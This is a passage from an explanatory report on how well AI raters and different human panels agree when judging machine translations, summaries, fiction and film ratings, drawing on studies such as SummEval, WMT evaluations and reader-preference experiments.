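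Other results fit this explanation. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but older metrics with access to a reference translation beat them on individual segments. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best automatic raters in that competition scored 9 to 13 per cent on locating errors, against 47 per cent for people. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that system-level scores from fairly small open models correlated with human judgements more closely than human raters agreed with each other.

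Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If an AI rater gives a score of 90 instead of 0 to every translation in the wrong variety of Arabic, a million segments will produce the same wrong ranking as a thousand. A developer who uses AI raters to compare systems should therefore worry more about mistakes that favour one system over another than about noisy scores for single sentences.

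### Letting people correct an AI rater

People can also start from an AI rater's work and correct it. Riley and colleagues tested this by giving professional translators the errors marked by two automatic MQM raters to review. The translators didn't know where the marks came from. They deleted about a quarter of them, changed another quarter and kept the rest. For every 100 errors the AI raters marked, the translators also added about 174 new ones for Chinese–English and 202 for English–German.

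Starting from AI marks generally made the final ratings better. Riley and colleagues compared ratings against the best standard available, which was a set of human ratings that another human rating pass had reviewed. Translators who corrected an AI rater's marks usually came closer to this standard than those who started from scratch, and took slightly less time. No AI rater had contributed to the standard, so the improvement can't be explained by both sets of ratings copying the same AI.

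People may too readily accept what the machine gives them. To test this, the researchers planted false major errors on words that none of three earlier human raters had marked. Translators left 13 per cent of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 per cent in English–German. Most translators did much better than these rates, but one English–German translator left 79 per cent unchanged. A developer could plant a few false errors to identify raters like this one before trusting their work.

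Vilém Zouhar, Tom Kocmi and Mrinmaya Sachan tried a similar approach with ESA in 2025. According to a summary by Almaghout and colleagues, raters who saw an AI's suggested errors marked 1.6 errors per segment, against 0.5 without help, and were more consistent. Some of that consistency may come from raters accepting the same suggestions. The method also saved about a quarter of the budget because people didn't rate segments in which the AI found no errors.

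Skipping segments is riskier than correcting them, because a person who never sees a translation can't notice errors the AI missed. A model that rated the Modern Standard Arabic translations as flawless would have removed them from the human raters' queue, although they were the ones that most needed human review.

### Human rating in the 2026 competition

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system submitted to its 2026 competition, except perhaps obviously bad ones, instead of using automatic scores to choose which systems people would rate. It also planned to show raters several translations together. The published report, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale".

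An English–Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues shows the appeal of this approach. When professional translators saw three translations side by side instead of one, their average time per segment fell from 78 to 54 seconds, and the typical difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. An error in one translation can alert the rater to the same error in another. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, and were slightly less consistent with their own earlier scores. Even the 78-second average is far below the six minutes that Popov and colleagues' translators took.

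The competition for automatic raters used these human scores as its standard. Its report, which *Hy-MT3* also cites, is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". According to WMT's 2026 task description, any reference translations the organisers supplied would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and checked. An automatic rater that relies on such a reference may favour systems that translate like the machine that produced it, so human ratings are also needed to detect that bias.

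## Who can judge a summary?

Raters can check a translation sentence by sentence, because a good one keeps everything in the source. Since a summary leaves most of the source out, its raters also have to decide whether it kept the right things. To do that, they must read the whole source and have some idea of what matters in it. The two SummEval panels gave scores that were almost unrelated, which shows how differently people can judge summaries.

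### Two panels with the same instructions

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) gave both panels the same 1,600 summaries and the same instructions. Raters saw each news article with several of its summaries and scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

| Criterion | What raters judged |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences form an organised whole |
| Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement |
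| Fluency | Whether each sentence is well formed |
| Relevance | Whether the summary has the important content and nothing else |

The five crowd workers had long records of approved work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The three experts had written about automatic summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Their expertise in summarisation research doesn't necessarily make them experts in what newspaper readers need.

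After the first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did (alpha was 0.41 against 0.49). They agreed more than the crowd workers only after a second round, which the crowd workers did not have. In that round, an expert whose score differed from a colleague's by more than 2 points had to reconsider it. If there was no obvious outlier, all three experts reconsidered their scores.

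Some examples suggest that the crowd missed differences in quality that the experts noticed. Several systems summarised a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One summary was accurate and well written, and the experts gave it 5.0 on every measure, while the crowd's averages ranged from 3.4 to 3.8. Another stated that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd gave it 3.4. A third contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and the crowd gave it 2.8, not far below the crowd's fluency score for the good summary. Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it was.

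The crowd's agreement was also oddly uniform across criteria. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) calculated alpha separately for each criterion and found that the crowd's was always between 0.48 and 0.51. The experts' alpha was 0.80 for consistency but only 0.40 for relevance. Agreement should be higher for consistency, because an article either supports a statement or doesn't, while which of its points are most important is partly a matter of opinion.

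Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowd workers formed one overall impression of a summary and let it influence all four scores. Narayanan found some evidence of this, but not enough to explain the gap. If the crowd had been rating overall quality, its overall scores should have followed the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07. The crowd wasn't rewarding length either. About 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in its scores depended on which article a summary came from, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Perhaps some crowd workers were partly rating how interesting the news was, but nobody has tested this.

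### An AI rater that agrees with one panel

Narayanan had an AI rater score the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average. The table gives the correlations for the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-32B, alongside the held-out human baselines.

| | AI rater and experts | One expert and the other two | AI rater and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
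| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The AI rater therefore looks fairly good when compared with the experts and useless when compared with the crowd. Between the smallest model and one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest model did.

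The AI rater's scores, like the experts', also depended more on which system was being rated than the crowd's did. Differences between the 16 systems explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the AI rater's scores, 26 per cent in the experts' and 1 per cent in the crowd's.

The AI rater's correlations with the experts were about the same for relevance and consistency. But the experts agreed closely with each other about factual errors and much less about what was important, so compared with their own baseline, the AI rater did as well as a person on relevance and much worse on consistency.

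The comparison is harder to interpret because only the experts had a second round, in which they saw one another's scores. This presumably brought their scores closer together, which makes the expert baseline harder for an AI rater to reach. It can't fully explain why the AI rater agreed more with the experts than with the crowd, since the model wasn't given anyone's scores. But the experts may also have corrected mistakes that would have lowered the AI rater's correlation with them. Giving a crowd panel the same second round would help separate the effect of expertise from that of the procedure.

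The AI rater's agreement with the experts does not prove the experts right either. Anyone who reads the article can confirm that the experts were right about the manhole cover. Relevance ratings can't be checked this way, and the model may have learned the same conventions about good summaries that summarisation researchers follow.

Many researchers would never notice the split because they average all the human ratings together. If two panels' scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and an AI rater correlates at 0.55 with one panel and 0.04 with the other, its correlation with the average of the two panels is (0.55 + 0.04)/√2 = 0.42. That figure doesn't describe the AI's agreement with either panel.

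Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, which tested 17 AI raters on SummEval. They estimated each summary's overall quality from the AI ratings and again from the human ones. For the seven largest models, the two estimates correlated at 0.41 when the human ratings came from all eight people and at 0.69 when they came only from the experts.

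Cong and colleagues also predicted each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion. They called a case hard if the actual ratings were unusually far from the predictions. By this measure, consistency was hard for AI raters in 75 per cent of cases and for people in 51 per cent, while coherence was hard for AI raters in 35 per cent and for people in 57 per cent. They suggest sending people the cases that are likely to be hard only for AI. But a rating far from its prediction can be correct. For example, a fluent, well-organised summary that contains a false claim should get a consistency rating far below the one predicted from its overall quality.

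AI raters can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked three models, three times each, whether the same summaries were factually consistent with their sources. The alpha between a model's three sets of answers was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Taking the majority of the three answers made every model slightly more accurate. Switching off the randomness made the answers repeatable but no more accurate.

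### Checking a summary fact by fact

Since people agree more about facts than about importance, a researcher might ask them only about facts. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) did this by breaking a reference summary of each article into the smallest separate facts they could. Crowd workers then decided whether each fact appeared in a system's summary, and the summary's score was the share of those facts it contained.

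Suppose the reference for the heart drug article contains five facts: researchers tested a new drug, it prevented heart attacks, 2,000 patients took part, the dose was 10 mg, and some patients felt dizzy. The commuter's summary has the first two, so it scores 0.4.

Workers' alpha on this task was about 0.75. When the same pool of workers scored summaries from 1 to 5 on how well they covered the article's important content, alpha was only 0.22. The difference is therefore probably due to the question rather than the workers' skill.

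Workers also rated summaries without seeing the article, so they couldn't know whether anything important was missing. Across 12 systems, their average scores with and without the article correlated at 0.93. Both sets of scores rose with summary length, and neither was closely related to the share of facts present after Liu and colleagues adjusted that share for length. The workers seem to have applied their general preferences about summaries even when asked about a particular article.

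The choice of question changed which system won. The table shows four systems and the reference summaries themselves.

| | Score without the article (1–5) | Score with the article (1–5) | Reference facts present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | **3.72** | **3.76** | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | **43%** |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 30% |
| Reference summaries | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

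GPT-3 came first on both ordinary scores and last on facts. A system earns a high fact score by resembling the reference summaries, which the workers liked least of all, as the bottom row shows. This may explain GPT-3's mixed results, though the workers could also have been swayed by its style. The references were bullet points from news websites, run together into a paragraph. Fabbri and colleagues found that some contained advertisements for other articles.

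Like other checklists, this one only moves the subjective decision, in this case to whoever wrote the reference. Every fact counts equally, so the dizziness is worth as much as the prevention of heart attacks. Anything the reference doesn't mention has no effect on the score, so a summary with all five facts would score 1.0 even if it added that the drug cures cancer, or if its sentences were in a confusing order.

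Even the list of facts depends on who writes it. "2,000 patients took 10 mg" could be one fact or two, and *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that annotators divide texts differently because nobody has defined what counts as one fact. The alpha of 0.75 doesn't measure this variation, since all the workers received the same list.

### When most of a summary is true

Raters could instead check each statement in the summary against the article, as consistency requires. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether people apply that rule when they give a whole summary a single label.

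In the study, five AI raters labelled each sentence of a summary separately. Each rater's labels were then either averaged or combined under a strict rule that gives 0 if any sentence is false. A summary with two supported sentences and one false one therefore scores 0.67 on the average and 0 under the strict rule. On two of four public datasets, the existing labels for whole summaries correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five AI raters. On the other two, this held for three of the five. People apparently often accept a summary that is mostly true.

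This pattern could also arise if the AI raters wrongly flagged good sentences, because one false alarm is enough to fail a summary under the strict rule. In one dataset, all five AI raters had flagged the same sentence in 40 per cent of the summaries labelled faithful. To check for false alarms, a person reviewed 28 such sentences and confirmed that 22 contained real errors. The share of summaries flagged this way was 2 to 14 per cent in the other three datasets.

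An AI rater would have scored lower for catching those 22 errors than for missing them, because catching them meant disagreeing with people. For consistency, higher agreement with human labels can therefore mean worse checking. Asking people to label every sentence would be slower, but it would stop them from judging several claims on one good impression.

### Crowd workers and long sources

Checking every claim takes longer when the source is long, and many crowd workers don't do it. *LongEval* (2023) describes a test in which raters looked for errors that researchers had planted in summaries of long texts. Mechanical Turk workers with a special qualification and good approval records were right 62 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Because the researchers knew where the errors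 were, this is evidence that the freelancers were more accurate, as well as more likely to agree with each other.

Screening and bonuses may not fix the problem. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied the short "highlights" that a travel website generates from hotel descriptions. They ran three pilot studies, hired 124 native English speakers with good records and promised a bonus for careful work. Each person marked errors in eight highlights and in two more that served as attention checks. One check described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River. Only 24 per cent of the workers passed the checks, but two of the AI models tested, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed them.

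The workers' main fault was marking errors that weren't there. The company's specialists reviewed 60 of the marks and found no error in 32 of those cases. The problem was worse with longer descriptions, probably because workers who couldn't quickly find a detail assumed the system had invented it.

The models passed the checks, but they weren't good raters either. The errors that o3-mini marked were real, but it marked very few. GPT-4o marked far too many, often for nonsensical reasons. On longer descriptions, two groups of workers' marks overlapped more with each other (F1 of 0.34) than with Gemma3's or GPT-4o's (0.16 to 0.26). On shorter ones, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the workers' about as much as the workers' did with each other. But most of these workers had failed the checks, so overlap with them is a poor measure of how well anyone rates. Attention checks can expose careless raters,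 but a rater who passes them may still miss a subtle exaggeration.

### Careful raters with different tastes

Careful raters may still want different summaries. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared summaries by freelance writers with those of a 2022 version of GPT-3. Both kinds were about 50 words long, but the writers reworded the article much more than the model, which tended to copy phrases. Six raters who had passed a qualification test judged the same 100 pairs of summaries.

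The raters agreed moderately about which summary contained more facts (alpha was 0.32) but hardly at all about which was better overall (0.07). Their combined preferences were split evenly between the writers and the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stable individual tastes in style. One rater had reworded heavily when writing summaries for the study, but preferred the model's copied phrases 57 per cent of the time.

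That case is striking, but it is weak evidence. Over 100 pairs, a rater with no preference would typically land within about 5 points of 50 per cent, so 57 per cent could easily be due to chance. No rater judged the same pairs twice, so some of the disagreement may reflect raters' indecision.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) had a clearer result on harder material. It compared human summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources included very long documents, groups of related documents and texts in 24 languages. Crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66 and 90 per cent of the time. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

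The five models also rated the summaries, not counting each model's ratings of its own. They preferred the human summaries even more often, 70 to 95 per cent of the time, so they evidently weren't just favouring text that sounded like their own. The result shows that AI raters and crowd workers can reach similar conclusions about difficult texts, though newer models may write better summaries.

The researchers monitored agreement among the crowd workers and report an alpha of at least 0.7, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowd. The human summaries may simply have been better by a margin that most raters could notice. If so, AI raters and people could still disagree about closer comparisons.

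### What "agrees with humans" can mean

Even with a single panel of experts, the agreement rate depends on how researchers define agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an AI rater that agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent. The first standard can be very easy to meet. If two doctors call a summary acceptable and a third calls it unacceptable, an AI rater that must choose between those answers will match at least one doctor either way.

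AI raters have done well where an institution has already decided what a summary is for. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* had AI and expert raters assess summaries of patients' records with the same structured questionnaire. According to *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the best model had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing one of the human raters with the model did not significantly change the questionnaire's reliability. These results support using the model to rate these summaries with this questionnaire, but not to decide which news summary a reader would prefer.

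A claim that an AI rater agrees with humans about summaries is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the humans were and what they judged. If they judged whether a summary was true to its source, they should have checked every sentence, and where the AI rater disagrees with them, someone should go back to the source to see who is right. If they judged whether the summary kept the right information, the source can't settle disagreements, so the raters should be the intended readers or someone entitled to decide for them. An AI rater that matches summarisation researchers on relevance has learned what those researchers consider important, which may not be what the readers want to know.

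## Who can judge whether a story is good or enjoyable?

Raters can check a summary's claims against its source, but a story has no such source. Developers who want to know whether a model writes good fiction therefore depend almost entirely on readers' reactions. Quality and enjoyment can differ, since someone can admire a novel without finishing it, or read a thriller quickly despite disliking the prose. Most studies of AI fiction measure perceived quality, so they are weaker evidence about enjoyment than they may seem.

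### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained and untrained readers to judge the same passages. 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by each author. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

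The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors by training a separate copy further on each author's complete works, except the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Here it is the odds that readers choose the AI passage divided by the odds that they choose the human one, so a ratio above 1 favours the AI.

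These odds ratios make the choices look more lopsided than they were. If readers pick the AI passage 58 times out of 100, its odds are 58/42 = 1.38 and the human passage's odds are 42/58 = 0.72, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. The table therefore also shows the share of choices that each ratio implies.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (27% chose AI) | 1.82 (57%) |
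| Writing quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Match to the author's style, prompted AI | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

When the models were only prompted, trained writers thought the human passage was better written almost three times out of four, while general readers tended to prefer the AI passage. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passage.

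Fine-tuning seems to have removed a recognisable style. An automatic detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the more confident the detector was, the less often trained writers chose the passage. This pattern was much weaker among general readers. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect on the writers.

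The two groups in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) also gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers mostly praised passages for being clear, well organised and easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Many writers lost confidence in their taste when they learned that they had preferred AI passages. Some decided that the point of writing was the process and intention behind it.

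These results are limited because 450-word passages can't show whether a model can sustain a plot, and the writers were imitating other authors rather than doing their own best work. There were only 30 fine-tuned AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human passages. The models date from 2024.

Less formal tests have had similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a test with eight very short stories, and his 964 voters also preferred the AI ones, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The participants in each test chose to take part, so they may not be typical readers.

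### Can a group have a preference when its members barely agree?

The trained writers agreed with one another more about the quality of prompted passages (kappa 0.41) than the general readers did (kappa 0.08). Yet the general readers' average preference for AI writing was far too strong to be due to chance.

These findings are compatible because kappa measures whether readers agree about particular pairs, not whether they favour one side overall. If every reader had a 57 per cent chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, two readers would agree on only 51 per cent of pairs (0.57² + 0.43²), and kappa would be close to zero. With 19 general readers for each of 150 pairs, there are 2,850 choices. If those choices are independent, the margin of error is about 2 points, which is small enough to distinguish 57 per cent from an even split.

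When trained writers judged the fine-tuned passages, they chose the AI 58 per cent of the time, almost exactly the general readers' figure for prompted passages. But the writers' kappa was 0.67, which implies that two writers picked the same passage about 84 per cent of the time, against about 55 per cent for two general readers. The writers mostly agreed on which AI passages were better than the human ones and which were worse. A developer who saw only the averages would think the two groups had reacted in the same way.

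Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers because tastes vary, but only repeat ratings could rule out haste or indifference.

If we treat kappa as the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average of three trained writers and 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers. About 24 general readers would be as reliable as three writers, but they would still not reproduce the writers' judgements, because the two groups had opposite preferences on prompted passages. A large panel of students likewise failed to reproduce the poets' ratings of poems.

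### Two types of reader

Some studies find that people prefer AI stories and others find the reverse. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggest that this is largely because the studies used different kinds of reader. They reanalysed five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI text in four of the datasets.

| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | Preferred AI |
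|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses by average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Stories by writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| Literary critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| Critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two texts the reader would rate higher, and looked at which features the model relied on. The readers fell into two groups. In one, mainly lay readers, sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability mattered most. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to the variety of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the emotional course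 of the story. Literature students were divided between the two.

The grouping is suggestive because the researchers didn't tell the program who was an expert. But each reader rated texts from only one dataset. If the stories in a dataset hardly differ in vocabulary, vocabulary can't predict readers' choices there, even if they care about it. The two types of reader may therefore partly reflect two types of story. The experts also compared AI with much better human writers than the business students did, so expertise can't fully explain the fall from 57.6 to 2.2 per cent.

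Chakrabarty and colleagues' study doesn't have this problem, since both groups judged the same passages, and it still found a large difference. Trained readers do seem to look for different things than lay readers. But lay readers don't all share the same taste. A kappa of 0.08 is low enough that they could often disagree about which clear, readable passage they like.

### Can AI raters recognise creativity?

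*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested an AI rater on stories by more recent models. The study used 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 20 stories each from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. A mixed group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. The AI rater, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated the same stories on the same scales.

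| | People: human stories | People: AI stories | AI rater: human stories | AI rater: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets about equally. The AI stories scored clearly higher only on elaboration and authenticity. The AI rater gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so those scores could not be used to choose between them.

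The AI rater was not much better at ranking the human stories. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put all the stories in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. Between the AI rater and people, tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.23 means the AI rater and the people agreed on which of two stories was more creative about 62 per cent of the time.

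Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, which limits how high these figures could go. Suppose one reader's reliability was 0.1, close to the kappa of 0.08 among Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers. The average of 2.2 such ratings would have a reliability of 0.20, and even a perfect rater would correlate with it at only about 0.44, which corresponds to a tau of roughly 0.29. On that assumption, 0.23 for creativity would be quite a good result, but 0.01 for surprise would still be very poor.

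The AI rater's creativity scores also seem to have measured something different from people's. People's creativity scores rose with their scores for novelty, originality and surprise, whereas the AI rater's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. Such a rater would tend to give high scores to a richly described but predictable story.

Machine translation may have made the study's human and AI stories seem more alike to participants than they were. Every story was available in Italian, the native language of 105 of the 115 participants, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories. Some participants may therefore have read the human stories in an AI's wording when comparing them with the AI stories.

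Other AI raters do better on a narrower task. When Fein and colleagues tested whether AI raters could pick which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73 per cent of the time. The researchers' own models, trained on about 44,000 such pairs, reached 78 per cent. The pairs were relatively easy because the researchers had removed those with similar numbers of votes.

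The trained rater was less successful with new stories and readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote sets of 64 stories for 40 prompts, and the rater picked the best and worst for each prompt. A new group of crowd workers preferred its "best" story 56.4 per cent of the time. However, two of Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers would have agreed with each other only about 55 per cent of the time. If the crowd workers were similarly divided, nobody could have predicted their individual choices very well.

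Success with Reddit voters also didn't carry over to experts. Fein and colleagues tried the same rater on 144 comparisons from the study that included *New Yorker* stories, where critics and writers had judged the stories. It was right 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

### Humour

Humour should be a good test of a rater, because listing a joke's features rarely explains why it is funny. It also matters to readers. In Fein and colleagues' pairs of Reddit stories, witty, ironic or darkly comic dialogue helped to predict which story they preferred.

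The evidence on whether AI is funny varies with the task and the people it is compared with. In 2023, Carlos Gómez-Rodríguez and Paul Williams asked models and writing students for a story in which Ignatius J. Reilly, the pompous hero of *A Confederacy of Dunces*, fights a pterodactyl. According to Marco and colleagues, the best models matched or beat the students on fluency and coherence, but the students were better at subtle humour. In 2024, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that raters considered ChatGPT's short jokes funnier than most jokes by ordinary people.

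Both studies used older models, and neither tested whether an AI rater can tell a good joke from a bad one. Many jokes depend on surprise, so Llama's failure to track people's ratings of surprise is a bad sign, but newer models may do better.

### What happens when readers think AI wrote the story?

Readers' opinions also depend on who they think the author is. In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), people rated ChatGPT's stories higher than human ones, but they rated any story higher if they thought a person had written it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and the researchers sometimes lied about the author. In two further experiments, people who tried to identify the human story were right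 about 40 per cent of the time in one and 52 per cent in the other.

The researchers used only three stories of each kind, so ChatGPT's advantage may be weak evidence about AI fiction in general. The effect of the label is more convincing because they put both labels on the same stories.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found the same effect in 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Ratings of identical writing fell by an average of 6.2 per cent when readers believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Describing the AI in more human terms, or as a person's collaborator, didn't reliably reduce the fall. Readers considered the writing less authentic, which statistically explained at least part of the fall. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may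 have changed since.

AI raters can be even more sensitive to labels. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two versions better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

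| Labels on the two versions | People who chose AI's version | AI raters that chose AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the AI raters' choices by 34.3. A developer should therefore remove any sign of authorship before asking an AI rater to judge a story. Without labels, the AI raters had no overall preference for AI writing, unlike the one Tutone and colleagues tested. The tasks were very different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that every AI rater favours AI stories.

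### Do people agree with their own ratings?

Even without labels, people often change their ratings when they rate something again. In a 2003 study by Dan Cosley and colleagues, users of the film recommendation website MovieLens re-rated films and gave the same number of stars as before only about 60 per cent of the time. Xavier Amatriain and colleagues had 118 people rate the same 100 films three times and reported in 2009 that a person's ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five.

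Still, people agree with themselves much more than with one another. Will Hill and colleagues reported in 1995 that people's film ratings correlated at 0.83 with their ratings of the same films about six weeks later. In a sample of MovieLens users, alpha between different people was only about 0.2. The two statistics come from different groups and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that much of the disagreement about films must come from differences in taste.

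People in these studies didn't watch the films again before re-rating them. They may have remembered their opinion of a film better than the experience of watching it, which would make their enjoyment look more stable than it was.

Other people's opinions can also change what someone reports or chooses. When Cosley and colleagues showed users a false prediction of how they would rate a film, the users' new ratings moved towards the prediction.

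The Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, tested this on a larger scale. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The website assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

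Seeing the counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that did best when visitors couldn't see the counts rarely did poorly when they could, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. In a follow-up study, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the popularity ranking. Many songs falsely shown as popular became popular, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

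Visitors may have listened to the popular songs first, so the experiment doesn't prove that seeing the download counts changed how much anyone enjoyed a song. It does show that download counts are a poor measure of quality when people can see one another's choices. Reddit users can see votes too, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social dynamics, posting time and an author's reputation may affect how people vote. An AI rater that predicts Reddit votes may have learned some of these influences as well as what makes a story good.

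### An AI rater that has never watched a film

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o mini only a list of 100 films and asked it to pretend to be "an average movie watcher" and rate them by how much it liked them. The researchers then replaced the ratings of each of 19 MovieLens users in turn with the model's, and calculated the group's alpha each time.

Alpha was 0.199 for the people alone and 0.199 on average with the model in the group. The researchers set a margin of 0.025, based on how much alpha differed between two groups of people, and the model passed their test for statistical equivalence to a person. Random ratings in place of a person's lowered alpha to 0.164 and failed the test.

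Fitting in with a group whose members barely agree isn't very hard. Replacing one person out of 19 also can't change alpha much, since even random ratings lowered it by only 0.035. Fitting in with the group on average doesn't mean the model could predict which films a particular user would like.

More importantly, the model can't have been reporting how much it enjoyed the films, because it hadn't seen them. He and his colleagues suggest that it had learned common opinions from text about films. Someone who has read a lot about *Titanic* but never watched it could also guess a plausible rating. A developer who wants to predict the average rating of a well-known film may not care whether the model's rating comes from other people's opinions. But a model can't rate a new story this way if nobody has discussed it.

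### Does a rating measure enjoyment?

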